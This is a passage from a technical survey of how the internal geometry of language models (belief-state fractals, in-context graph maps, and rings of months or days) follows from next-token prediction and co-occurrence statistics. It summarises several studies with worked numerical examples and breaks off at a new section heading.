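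They also found that the relationships among histories don't depend much on the futures used to measure them. If one row is close to a weighted sum of others, it usually stays close when the researchers scramble the tokens of all the futures. Different models also share many of these relationships.

Golowich and colleagues prove that a language model whose table has exactly rank d is equivalent to a simple machine that keeps d numbers as its state. Each new token selects a matrix that multiplies the state, and another matrix converts the state into logits. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) builds on this equivalence. The state summarizes everything in the past that affects future tokens, but a transformer with such outputs need not compute it in any of its layers. The table comes from a trained model's logits, so it can't replace M* in a derivation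 from text.

### Final-layer vectors during training

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how many dimensions the final vectors of real models occupy. They ran 15,000 web texts through checkpoints of OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Pythia models with up to 12 billion, recording the vector at each text's last token. They measured the spread of these vectors with an effective rank, which would be 10 if the variance were divided equally among ten directions.

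The effective rank collapses, then grows two- to threefold, then shrinks again, while the loss falls almost steadily. During the growth phase, the models' probabilities agree increasingly with counts of short phrases in the training data, and this agreement peaks near the end of the phase. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rises mostly while the rank is shrinking again.

The order-of-learning result could explain the first two phases. The vectors start out random and spread over many directions, then the strongest mode dominates, and weaker modes join it one at a time. The result does not predict the contraction, because under a squared-error loss each mode stops growing when it reaches its final size. Li and colleagues reproduced all three phases in a linear model with the standard loss, but only when some classes were much more common than others and the vectors had fewer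 coordinates than there were classes. Zhao and colleagues' theorems assume at least as many coordinates as tokens, which rules out the second condition.

The same three phases appear in intermediate layers, so the changes aren't specific to the output. But effective rank measures only the number of dimensions, not whether contexts with the same next tokens align or whether months form a circle.

### What the free vectors leave out

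Of the analyses of trained transformers so far, Zhao and colleagues' comes closest to deriving the geometry from text alone. It assumes that the network can map any context to any vector, so it predicts the same geometry for a transformer with two layers as for one with a hundred. The result applies to the vectors that the output matrix multiplies, not to the layers that produce them.

We also can't assume that middle layers follow the same rule. A vector from the last layer affects only the prediction of the next token, but a vector in a middle layer also supplies keys and values to every later position, so training shapes it to help predict much later tokens too. After "She was born in March", the next token may be a period whatever the month, but the month could matter three sentences later. Contexts with the same next tokens can therefore align in the last layer while remaining distinct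 in the middle layers.

Zhao and colleagues defend the assumption as a way to separate the effect of next-token prediction from the details of an architecture. They expect the result to hold for any network that is expressive enough and trained for long enough. Their own comparison suggests that the expressiveness and training required vary a great deal between architectures. They replaced the transformer with a 20-layer MLP that had about eight times as many parameters. The MLP reproduced the coarse pattern but not the fine one, and its loss stayed about 0.01 above the minimum. Zhao and Thrampoulidis list how transformers fit into the theory as an open problem.

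The replies on vector size are more encouraging. Real models have far fewer coordinates than tokens, but Zhao and Thrampoulidis expect training to keep the strongest d modes, as it does in word2vec. This happened in a preliminary simulation with the squared-error loss. In an earlier test with 104 tokens, Zhao and colleagues reduced the final vectors from 128 coordinates to 64, which slowed training but left the geometry of the contexts similar.

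Long contexts are a bigger problem because most of them occur only once in any corpus, and a context that occurs once has a single 1 in its row. If all rows were like this, two contexts would either have the same next token or share none, and the similarity of two months would depend only on how frequent each one is. Zhao and Thrampoulidis note that when tokens are equally frequent, all modes have equal strength and no categories emerge. A model would also have to memorize the corpus to reach the lowest possible loss, since every context would have only one continuation.

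They reply that a model trains on every prefix of a text, and short prefixes recur. "In the month of" has many continuations, even if every long text containing it is unique. These shorter contexts add rows with several 1s, which give the output vectors some structure. The output vectors then determine the positions of the contexts that occur only once.

In the month example, adding ten one-off contexts for each month to the twelve that allow three months leaves the waves the same but makes their strengths more equal. The circle's share of the spread among the output vectors falls from 39% to 22%, compared with 18% if there were no structure at all. One-off contexts outnumber repeated ones by far more in a large corpus than in this example, so the predicted circle would nearly vanish.

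A trained model avoids this outcome by treating similar contexts alike, including contexts it has never seen. The free-vector theory doesn't connect a long context to its own last few words or to a paraphrase. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their model lists contexts without regard to the tokens in them. To apply the theory to ordinary text, we would have to merge rows that the network treats as equivalent, using a rule that doesn't come from the network itself. For data from a known source, we can merge contexts that lead to the same belief state, because they have the same distribution over everything that follows.

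## Belief states in transformers trained on hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model is a random source of tokens with an internal state that the tokens only partly reveal. At each step, the source emits a token and either moves to a new state or stays where it is, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Someone who knows the source but sees only the tokens can work out how likely each state is, and this list of probabilities is the belief state. We can calculate the belief state for any context before training a network, and use it to predict where the network should place that context.

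### Updating a belief

One example is a source with two states that stays in its current state with probability 0.9 at each step. State 1 emits "a" with probability 0.8 and "b" with probability 0.2, and state 2 does the reverse. Before any tokens arrive, each state has a probability of 0.5.

Suppose the first token is "a". State 1 is four times as likely as state 2 to produce it, so the belief in state 1 rises to 0.8. The source may then switch states, which lowers the belief to 0.8·0.9 + 0.2·0.1 = 0.74. If the second token is also "a", we multiply the belief in each state by that state's probability of producing "a", which gives 0.74·0.8 = 0.592 for state 1 and 0.26·0.2 = 0.052 for state 2. Dividing 0.592 by their sum gives a new belief in state 1 of 0.92.

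If the first token is "b" instead, the belief in state 1 falls to 0.2. Allowing for a possible switch raises it to 0.26, and the "a" that follows raises it to 0.58.

The next token is "a" with probability 0.70 after "aa" and 0.54 after "ba", although both contexts end in "a". No matrix with one row per word can represent this difference.

The general rule needs one matrix T(x) for each token x. Its entry in row i and column j is the probability that a source in state i moves to state j and emits x. If η is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, the new belief is

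η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)·**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones. The denominator is the total probability of x, and dividing by it makes the new beliefs add up to one.

Beliefs about two states lie on a line segment, and beliefs about three states lie in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. Each new token moves every point of the triangle according to the rule above. Repeating these moves often produces a fractal, a shape that contains smaller, distorted copies of itself.

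### The fractal in the residual stream

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for this shape in a small transformer with four layers, one attention head per layer, 64 coordinates and a context window of ten tokens. They trained it to predict the next token of Mess3, a source like the two-state example, with three states and three letters. Their version stays in the same state with probability 0.9, moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05, and emits the new state's own letter with probability 0.85.

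They calculated the correct belief for every possible input and used linear regression to find the matrix W and offset c that bring W·(activation) + c closest to that belief. In the last layer, the regression identified a plane in which the activations form the predicted fractal. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, which means a typical error of about 0.02 in a probability.

A regression with 64 coordinates can produce a desired shape from unrelated data. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs and fitted the regression again, and the points collapsed to the center of the triangle. Fitting on 20% of the data and testing on the rest gave about the same error as the full fit. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, so the untrained architecture doesn't explain the fractal.

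In Mess3, beliefs and next-token probabilities are linear functions of each other, so results on it can't show whether the network represents beliefs or only next-token probabilities. The researchers therefore trained a second transformer on a source called RRXOR, which emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1, and repeats. Someone who knows the position in the cycle expects 0 and 1 equally before either random bit. Their beliefs at these two points still differ, because before the second bit they have already seen the first, which helps determine the third.

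RRXOR has five states and 36 distinct beliefs. No single layer represented these beliefs well, but the activations of all layers joined into one vector did. Distances between the beliefs recovered from this vector matched the true distances with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token probabilities. Joining the layers gives the regression more coordinates, which improves any fit somewhat. Even so, studies that look for a month circle one layer at a time could miss a shape that is represented only across several layers.

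The theory of optimal prediction doesn't guarantee this linear geometry. A theorem shows that a recurrent network, which carries a single state from one token to the next, must keep everything in the past that bears on the future if it is to predict optimally. A transformer can read from earlier positions, so Shai and colleagues only hypothesize that the same holds for its layers. They also cite a transformer with weights set by hand that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

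### What one attention layer can compute

Exact belief updating is sequential, because the belief after ten tokens depends on the belief after nine. But attention reads all the earlier tokens at once and adds up their contributions. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out what shape a transformer's representations should have under this restriction. They tested the prediction on single-layer transformers trained on Mess3 with many different settings.

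They assume that attention starts from the long-run probabilities of the states, π, and adds a separate correction for each token:

r = π + Σ [Pr(current state | token at position s) − π]

with the sum over all positions s so far. Each correction is the change in belief that the token would justify if it were the only one anyone had seen.

In the two-state example, a new "a" gives a correction of +0.3 to the belief in state 1. One step later, the correction shrinks to 0.8·0.3 = 0.24 because the source may have switched states. A "b" gives the same corrections with a minus sign.

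| Tokens so far | Exact belief in state 1 | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.92 | 1.04 |
| ba | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| ab | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| bb | 0.08 | −0.04 |

The sums are close to the exact beliefs when the tokens disagree, but they overshoot when the tokens agree and can leave the range of possible probabilities. During a long run of "a"s, the exact belief levels off at 0.96 while the sum approaches 2.

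The shrinking factor, 0.8, is an eigenvalue of the source's transition matrix, which lists the probabilities of moving between states. In Mess3, let x be the probability of moving to each of the other two states. The corresponding eigenvalue is ζ = 1 − 3x, and it applies in every direction in the plane of the triangle. If A(d,s) is the attention that position d pays to an earlier position s, the attention pattern should satisfy

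A(d + m, s) = ζᵐ·A(d, s)

With x = 0.15, ζ is 0.55, so the attention a token receives falls by 45% with each further step, whatever the letters are.

The same argument predicts that the value vectors will point toward the corners of the triangle, one corner per letter, and that the token embeddings will be parallel to the value vectors. If a token's attention to itself follows the same decay, the embeddings should have no component in this plane.

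The trained transformers largely match the predictions. For x = 0.15, the value vectors form three clusters at the corners of a triangle, the embeddings lie near its center, and the attention weights closely follow the formula. After attention but before the MLP, the activations form a fractal that looks like the predicted one and clearly differs from the fractal of exact beliefs.

The match is close when a state emits its own letter with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and gradually worsens outside this range. The 2024 experiment used a probability of 0.85, which is outside the range. The embeddings at the first two positions also point opposite to the predicted direction, and Piotrowski and colleagues don't know why.

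The theory also predicts that a model needs more than one attention head when x is above 1/3. In that range, the source tends to leave its state, ζ is negative, and a token's correction changes sign at every step. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single head can't produce this pattern. Two heads can, if one attends to tokens at even distances and the other to tokens at odd distances, with opposite value vectors. In the experiments, models with one head learned a distorted geometry and predicted less well, while models with two heads learned the correct geometry and split even and odd distances between the heads.

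### What the MLP does, and what remains unexplained

The MLP turns the sums into something close to the exact beliefs. In the two-state example, it would have to lower 1.04 to 0.92 and leave 0.56 nearly unchanged. Piotrowski and colleagues describe the change in Mess3 as a smooth stretching and compressing that keeps distinct regions apart. They have formulas for the shape before and after the MLP, but none for how the MLP's weights transform the first into the second.

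The beliefs also don't account for all the variance in the final activations. Beliefs about three states vary in only two dimensions, but the top two principal components explain 71% to 98% of the variance, depending on the settings.

The first half of this computation resembles the word-embedding theory, because each correction depends on only one earlier token and its distance. In Mess3, next-letter probabilities determine beliefs (unless every letter is equally likely in every state), so we could compute the corrections from counts of how often one letter follows another at each distance. These co-occurrence tables, one per distance, take the place of M* for the attention layer. The MLP's contribution depends on combinations of several tokens, which pair counts don't contain.

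This goes further than a measured prediction, because the rate at which attention decays follows from the source alone, but it falls short of a full derivation. The researchers first noticed the exponential decay in trained models, then assumed that attention implements the sum of corrections and worked out the consequences. They don't explain why gradient descent arrives at this solution, whereas in the word2vec theory the embeddings follow from the training loss. They also modeled only one layer and expect deeper networks to behave in more complicated ways.

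### Several hidden variables at once

Any source of text is equivalent to a hidden Markov model with enough states, possibly infinitely many. Language would require far too many states for a residual stream with a few thousand coordinates to hold one probability per state. Twenty independent yes-or-no variables have 1,048,576 joint states, so a belief about them varies in 1,048,575 dimensions. A network that tracked each variable separately would need only 20 dimensions.

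Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether transformers save dimensions in this way. They ran five small independent sources, three of them versions of Mess3, and combined the five letters produced at each step into a single token. The transformer received only these tokens, numbered 0 to 431, with no indication that each one had five parts. The joint belief about all five sources varies in 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs vary in 10 in total.

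After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance of the activations. The theory predicts 10 by this measure if the network tracks the sources separately and 135 if it tracks them jointly. The directions used for different sources were also nearly perpendicular. The result held in a model with 480 coordinates, more than enough to represent the joint belief.

The researchers then replaced some tokens at random. An observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, so beliefs about the five sources become correlated, and tracking them separately loses information. The transformers still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With heavy noise, the activations later expanded into more dimensions, which improved the transformers' predictions. The early geometry is simpler than the one that predicts best, just as language models learn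 simple word statistics first.

In all five sources, the belief and the next-letter probabilities determine each other. The experiment therefore shows that the network separates the sources, but not whether it represents beliefs or next-letter predictions.

The separation begins in the token embeddings, which have about 12 non-negligible dimensions. We would expect the same number from co-occurrence counts. For two tokens a fixed distance apart, the probability of the pair is a product of five factors, one per source, and so is the probability expected by chance. PMI is the logarithm of their ratio, so the table of PMI values is a sum of five small tables. After we subtract the averages, the table for a source with three letters has at most two modes, and the table for a source with four letters has at most three. Three sources have three letters and two have four, so the total is at most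 12. The static theory may therefore be enough to explain the embeddings, while the beliefs also depend on how the layers combine different positions.

### Pretrained models that read an unfamiliar source

In all of these experiments, researchers trained the transformer on output from the source. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead gave the output of hidden Markov models to six pretrained language models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt was a sequence of 20,000 letters, written like "F Q V F Q". The researchers designed 30 of the 40 sources for the study, so those 30 are unlikely to be in the models' training data.

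The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then leveled off. The researchers fitted a linear regression on 1,000 of the last 5,000 positions and tested it on the other 4,000. At the best layer, R² was between 0.83 and 0.99 for every combination of model and source.

This geometry depends on statistics that come from the prompt, so no co-occurrence matrix from the training text could contain it. A theory of deep layers would therefore have to explain both how training shapes the weights and how the weights let a model learn new statistics from the prompt.

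The high R² values overstate how much the models have learned about the sources. For a typical source, Qwen predicted letters about as accurately as a simple predictor that uses only the last three to five letters. Beliefs calculated from short stretches of text were also surprisingly easy to decode when the researchers replaced the prompts with independent random letters. For most sources, though, decoding worked better on the real sequences once the stretches were long enough. In two of the four families of sources, the activations also predicted beliefs better than the true next-letter probabilities did.

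Balcells and colleagues then changed the part of the activations that encodes the belief. The models' predictions moved toward those that fit the new belief, while inserting a random belief had no such effect. Next-letter probabilities are a linear function of the belief, so the intervention changed both the belief and these probabilities. It remains unclear whether the models use the information in the belief beyond these probabilities to predict later letters.

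### Searching ordinary text

In ordinary text, nobody knows the hidden states, so there is no correct belief to compare with the activations. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B for triangles and similar shapes without using labels. Levinson grouped the 16,384 dictionary vectors of a sparse autoencoder and found 13 groups whose activations seemed to fill a shape with three or four corners. In one group, the corners appeared to correspond to first-, second- and third-person text.

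Such a shape can also arise when each dictionary vector covers its own region, so Levinson checked whether a token's position within the shape predicts the next token better than any single dictionary vector does. Five of the 13 groups passed on at least one of two kinds of sample, and none of three randomly assembled groups did. This is weak evidence, because if the five passes had fallen by chance among all 16 groups, the three random groups would all have failed about 29% of the time. Levinson calls the findings preliminary and says confirming them would require text with known hidden states.

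Another approach is to compare the activations with the model's own answers. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, had Llama 3.1 8B read short stories and rate after each sentence how happy, sad or frightening the story was. A linear function of the layer 9 activations predicted these ratings with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the activations came from the story alone, without the question. The ratings rise and fall sensibly with the plot, but the study has no independent standard for what they should be, so they can't test whether the model updates its beliefs correctly.

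### A ring of hidden states planted in text

In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) added known hidden states to text. Jerpelea had Gemma 2 2B write 400,000 short documents while pushing its activations in one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction was the hidden state. At each token, it stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbors on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter transformer on the documents without giving it access to the states.

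The ring's transition matrix is circulant, like the month block of M*, so its eigenvectors are the same waves. The wave that goes once around the ring has an eigenvalue of 0.985, and the next has 0.95. If evidence decays as it does in the attention formula for Mess3, the first wave falls to half its strength after 47 tokens and the second after only 14. Correct beliefs should therefore vary mostly around a ring, and those Jerpelea calculated do.

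Linear regression recovered these beliefs from the new model with an R² of 0.49. The R² was 0.41 on the same documents for a second model, trained on text in which the state could jump to any of the other seven. Most of the new model's score therefore comes from recognizing the current state, and only the remaining 0.08 comes from learning the ring structure.

Jerpelea also asked how the states are arranged, which is closer to the question about the months. Averaging the activations over all tokens written in each state gave eight points in the correct order around a ring. But just after a switch, the activations still contain evidence of the previous state. Because that state is always a neighbor, this alone would produce a ring. Jerpelea therefore repeated the analysis using only tokens that come before the first switch in each document.

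The ring then disappeared from the top two principal components, though a weaker ring remained. In layer 11, a once-around wave explained 38% of the variance among the eight points, compared with an average of 29% for points with no structure. The true order fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. It did not stand out in the second model, or in a third trained on text without planted states.

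Even this ring may come from beliefs rather than the arrangement of the states. A model that has learned the ring should always assign some probability to an unnoticed move to a neighbor, so its average belief gives neighbors more probability than distant states, even before the first switch. Averaging the calculated beliefs over the same tokens would show how much of the ring this effect explains.

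As a further step, Jerpelea proposes using a training corpus to estimate how a variable in ordinary text, such as syntax, changes from token to token. These estimates would predict the variable's geometry in a model such as OLMo.

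## Maps of graphs learned from a prompt or stored in weights

Training text repeats the order of the months many times, but a prompt can give familiar words a layout that appears in no training text. The deep layers of a transformer may then arrange the words' vectors to match that layout. *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with graphs, which are sets of points joined by links.

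### A random walk over sixteen words

Park and colleagues placed 16 common words, including "apple", "bird", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. Starting at one word, they repeatedly moved to a random neighbor (up, down, left or right) and wrote down each word they reached. The prompt consists only of this sequence, which can run to 1,400 words.

They gave such prompts to Llama 3.1 8B and averaged each word's vectors over the most recent 50 tokens. These averages resemble type centroids, but they cover one kind of prompt instead of a whole corpus. Early in the prompt, the top two principal components of the 16 averages show no grid. Later, the averages at layer 26 of 32 form one, with neighboring words next to each other. The researchers got similar results with a ring of 10 words, a honeycomb of 30, and four other Llama and Gemma models.

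The usual meanings of the words persist in earlier layers. "Apple" and "orange" were on opposite sides of one ring, and their vectors were close together in layer 6 but nearly opposite in layer 26.

### Energy and slow waves

To measure how well the vectors fit the graph, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between the vectors of linked words:

E = Σ ‖h(i) − h(j)‖²

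In Llama, the energy falls as the prompt grows and reaches its minimum shortly before the model's predictions start to improve quickly. The energy would also be zero if all words had the same vector. A second measurement, with the vectors scaled to a fixed spread to rule this out, gave similar but noisier results.

The energy also connects the map to the graph's eigenvectors. If each word has only one coordinate and x is the list of these coordinates, then E = xᵀLx, where L is the graph Laplacian, a matrix with each word's number of neighbors on the diagonal, −1 for every linked pair and 0 elsewhere. The eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues are the patterns that change least from neighbor to neighbor. The first of these is constant across all words, and centering removes it. Park and colleagues prove that if the vectors minimize the energy subject to a minimum spread in each of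 several directions, their first two principal components are the next two eigenvectors.

For a ring, L is circulant, so its eigenvectors are the same waves that describe the months. On a ring of ten words, a wave with n cycles has energy 2 − 2cos(2πn/10), which is 0.38 for one cycle, 1.38 for two and 4 for five. The two non-constant waves with the lowest energy are the one-cycle cosine and sine, which place the words on a ring when used as coordinates.

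Llama's principal components match the predicted eigenvectors closely for the grid and the ring, with cosines of 0.93 to 0.95, and less closely for the honeycomb, with cosines of about 0.75. The match confirms the predicted shape, but it doesn't show that Park and colleagues' hypothesis that Llama minimizes energy is correct.

### Days of the week in a new order

The researchers also tested words that already have a usual order, the days of the week. They placed the seven days on a ring in a scrambled order and listed pairs of neighbors from that ring. Llama's predictions followed the usual order at first, then gradually switched to the new one. In layer 21, the first two principal components of its vectors still showed the usual order, while the third and fourth showed the new ring.

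A ring in the third and fourth components is weaker evidence than it seems. The word-embedding theory already predicts a wave with two cycles a week in those components, and this wave arranges the days in a ring whose neighbors are three days apart (Monday, Friday, Tuesday and so on). If the scrambled order resembled this one, the ring could appear regardless of the prompt. The fall in the energy of those two components as the prompt grows is better evidence.

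### Counting co-occurrences within the prompt

Co-occurrence counts from the prompt could predict where "apple" will end up on a random grid, but counts from the training text could not. Karkada and colleagues suggest that language models do this task by computing co-occurrence statistics within the prompt, using a mechanism similar to matrix factorization.

They calculated word embeddings for a four-by-four grid on which association falls off exponentially with distance. Their evidence is that these embeddings reproduce the center of the grid accurately but distort the edges, as in Llama. To explain the mechanism, they cite earlier studies of how transformers learn simple random sources from a prompt, but they report no experiment on how Llama builds the grid.

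The distorted edges are weak evidence about the mechanism, because other explanations also predict them. In the lowest-energy map, the coordinates along one side of the grid are proportional to 0.92, 0.38, −0.38 and −0.92, so the outer gaps are about 30% narrower than the middle one. Park and colleagues instead attribute the irregular spacing to frequency, since a random walk visits each of the four central words twice as often as each corner word. One could test their explanation by adjusting the step probabilities so that the walk visits every word equally often. If frequency is the cause, the distortion should disappear.

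Counts from an actual walk would also differ from the exponential kernel. In a long walk, two linked central words follow each other at three times the chance rate, and a corner word and its neighbor at eight times the chance rate. The entries of M* for directly consecutive words would then be 1.00 and 1.56, although both pairs are one step apart on the grid. The hypothesis could be tested directly by computing M* from the prompt and comparing its eigenmodes with Llama's vectors as the prompt grows.

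### Averaging each word with the one before it

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, ICLR Blogposts, 2026) describes a simpler mechanism that may be enough to explain these maps. Some attention heads copy information from the previous token, and in a random walk the previous word is always a neighbor. Each word's vector, averaged over many occurrences, therefore contains a mixture of its neighbors' vectors.

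Arditi tested this idea without a language model, using 16 random vectors with 4,096 coordinates each. The vectors showed no structure at first. Arditi then added to each vector the average of its neighbors' vectors, and after this one step the top two principal components of the 16 vectors formed a clear grid.

A single averaging step can make a ring visible because it amplifies the waves with one cycle the most. Suppose ten words on a ring start with perpendicular vectors of equal length. All waves around the ring are then equally strong, and the one-cycle pair accounts for 22% of the spread. Adding to each vector the average of its two neighbors multiplies a wave with n cycles by 1 + cos(2πn/10), which is 1.81 for one cycle, 1.31 for two, 0.69 for three, 0.19 for four and zero for five. The one-cycle pair then accounts for 60% of the spread.

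Arditi also switched off attention heads in Llama. With all heads working, the total probability of the valid next words reached about 0.90 after 1,000 words.

| Heads switched off | Probability of valid next words | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | clear |
| 32 that attend most to the previous token | about 0.30 | lost |
| 32 strongest induction heads | about 0.40 | preserved |
| 32 random others | about 0.85 | not reported |

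In a random walk, the word that an induction head looks up is always a valid next step. Without these heads, Llama still has the map but predicts poorly. Arditi concludes that the map is a by-product of copying from the previous token, and that the lookup produces the predictions.

This account keeps part of Karkada and colleagues' proposal. The prompt's co-occurrence counts still shape the vectors, because averaging over the preceding words gives each one a weight that depends on how often it came before. But the model doesn't need to factorize anything, because the researchers' principal component analysis extracts the eigenvectors afterwards.

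The main difficulty is that heads that attend to the previous token work from the start of the prompt, but the grid becomes clear only after many words. Real heads also transform the vectors they copy, which the random-vector experiment leaves out. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) instead traces the map to a bias in language models toward slowly varying patterns. It derives this bias from two kinds of convergence, one as the prompt grows, in which the vectors for each word gather into a tight cluster, and another across layers. The paper proves that this process leads to the graph's layout.

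### Whether the model uses the map

*Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) describes the dispute as one over whether the model infers the whole graph or accumulates local transition counts. Ransome, in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (2026), replicated the main result and tried to reconcile the two views.

Park and colleagues had already tested whether the map affects predictions. In 1,000 prompts, they replaced the top two principal components of the last word's vector with those of another word's vector. Llama's most likely next word was then a neighbor of that other word in 61% of cases on the ring and 57% on the grid, compared with 20% and 17% when they changed nothing. When they replaced three components, the figures rose to 77% and 68%.

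The coordinates therefore matter, but each word has its own place on the map, so they also identify the word. Moving "apple" to the place of "bird" might only make later heads retrieve what followed "bird". The intervention can't show whether the model does this or uses the layout of the map.

A task that requires more than the next step is a better test. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori et al., 2026) tests models on such a task, called adaptive world modeling. Open-weight models had trouble using the new layout, even when their vectors encoded it. The best closed reasoning models tested were also unreliable.

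*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) adapts this task to separate building a representation from using it for predictions. A model sees fruit names laid out on a graph, then has to apply a move such as "two steps to the right". Rotating or reflecting the layout changes which way is "right", so the words alone don't define the move. The paper reports that worked examples in the prompt get models to use the layout. Models that fail to navigate may therefore have a usable map that the prompt hasn't led them to use.

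### A map in the weights

In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) studied graphs that networks must memorize during training. They trained networks from scratch on single links, with one node as the input and a linked node as the target. At test time, no prompt describes the graph.

A lookup table would fit these data. In such a table, each node u has a random vector Φ(u), with enough coordinates that different nodes' vectors are nearly perpendicular, and a matrix W is the sum of one term for each link. The score Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v) is high when u and v share a link and close to zero otherwise. The vectors only label the nodes, so the vectors of two nodes that share a neighbor are no more similar than those of any other pair.

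The trained networks instead learned node vectors that reflect distances across the whole graph, including between nodes that never appeared together in training. On small graphs, plots of the vectors resemble the graph. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found this in transformers, in Mamba (a sequence model without attention) and in a simple three-layer network. In these experiments the map is in the token embeddings, which are static vectors, so the later layers don't have to build it.

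The graph's eigenvectors explain how links can determine longer distances. The adjacency matrix has a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 elsewhere. Its square counts the two-step routes between nodes, and higher powers count longer routes. All these powers have the same eigenvectors, but the largest eigenvalues dominate more at higher powers. Vectors that emphasize the top eigenvectors therefore contain information about many-step routes, even though the network was trained only on single links.

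This information makes a difficult task easy. Noroozizadeh and colleagues used a graph in which many separate chains start from one central node. The network is given the last node of a chain and must name the first. With a lookup table, this would take one lookup per link, for up to ten links. The researchers argue that such a sequence of lookups is very hard to learn when training rewards only the final answer.

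Transformers were trained on all the links and on the answers for three quarters of the chains, then tested on the remaining chains. On graphs with up to 50,000 nodes, their accuracy was far above chance and in some cases reached 100%. They can do this because the first and last nodes of a chain have similar embeddings, so the network only has to pick the neighbor of the central node that is most similar to its input.

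In earlier experiments, every prompt contained a new graph of this type, and models trained on next-token prediction failed even on tiny graphs. Such a map may therefore work better stored in weights than given in a prompt. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the network in the newer experiment sees the same graph throughout training.

### Why the origin of this map is unclear

Noroozizadeh and colleagues considered several reasons why training might produce a map rather than a lookup table. The map appeared even in networks trained only on single links, so it doesn't depend on the chain task, which rewards knowledge of distant nodes. The networks also had room for a table, since small networks learned the links as a table when the researchers froze their embeddings at random values and kept everything else the same. In sufficiently wide networks, the map also appeared without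 weight decay or dropout, two common methods that discourage memorization.

Training also finds the table more easily. On small graphs, the table formed after two training steps, while the map took about 100. The map isn't necessarily more compact either, since a table needs one entry per link and a map needs a vector per node. The graph of chains has one link fewer than it has nodes, so its table can be described briefly.

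These experiments rule out the simplest explanations. The networks with frozen embeddings show that a table is possible, but not why a network doesn't stay with one when its embeddings can change.

Word2vec doesn't have this problem in the same way, because its embeddings have too few coordinates to keep the weak modes. Without that limit, strong modes still appear first, but under a squared-error loss the weak ones eventually reach full size too. The order of learning alone therefore doesn't explain why the map lasts.

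Noroozizadeh and colleagues therefore studied a two-layer model similar to Node2Vec, which applies the idea of word2vec to graphs. The model has no middle layer that could hold a lookup table. They conclude from experiments and a partial analysis that training with the standard prediction loss favors the top eigenvectors, even without a limit on dimensions. The model's map is also cleaner than a transformer's. They leave open why a deep network, which could store the table in its middle layers, still develops a map.

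### Hidden rules and the order of facts

Prompts can also create geometry for things other than graphs. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) gave people and language models a game with a hidden rule. Each of four nonsense words, such as "baf" and "teq", had a correct response, left or right, which earned $5 or $25. From time to time, all the correct responses reversed without warning. A player who understands the game can infer from one mistake that the correct responses for the other words have reversed too.

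In some sessions the models did this, and their accuracy rose from nearly zero on the first trial after a reversal to about 80% on the next. Zeng and Wang found that in these sessions, the activations of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models represent the two rules along a direction that stays similar across other conditions of the game. Lower layers already identify the nonsense word, while the direction for the rule is clearest in middle and higher layers.

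We would expect a belief state to have this geometry, because a belief about two possible rules is a single number. But Zeng and Wang compared averages for separate conditions, which can't show whether position along the direction tracks the probability of each rule. They also trained models with an extra loss term that favored this geometry in higher layers, and the share of sessions with successful inference rose 2.7-fold. The geometry may therefore help, although the extra training could have improved the models in other ways too.

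*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) studies short lists of facts, such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." Zhou recorded a model's vector at the end of a question about Alice and subtracted it from the vector for the same question about Bob. Averaged over many lists, this difference points in nearly the same direction as the difference for lists with new names, with cosines of 0.88 to 0.93 in three models. Swapping the order of the two facts almost reverses the average difference, with cosines of −0.82 to −0.93.

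Zhou concludes that the models find a fact by its place in the list, and describes the vector at the end of a question as

h = c + a(p) + error

where c depends on the list and a(p) is an address for place p that all lists share. To test this, Zhou took average differences between places and added them to the vectors for questions about new lists of four facts. The models then answered with the fact at the intended place in 84% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B, 54% for Gemma 3 4B and 36% for Llama 3.1 8B. Random directions of the same length almost never worked.

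Co-occurrence counts within the prompt can't explain this geometry unless they record order. If the sentences about Alice and Bob trade places, each name still shares a sentence with the same food, but the difference between the vectors for the two questions reverses. The addresses take time to develop. In early checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, the vectors are organized by the person in the question. By 42 billion training tokens they are organized by order of mention, though the model still can't answer the questions reliably.

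## Nested grammars and what successive layers learn

Months form a ring and graph nodes form a map, but many words differ mainly in how general they are. For example, "bird" covers every owl, and "animal" covers every bird. The word-embedding theory initially left out this relation. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) adds it by assuming that words closer together in a taxonomy co-occur more often.

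### Broad branches come first

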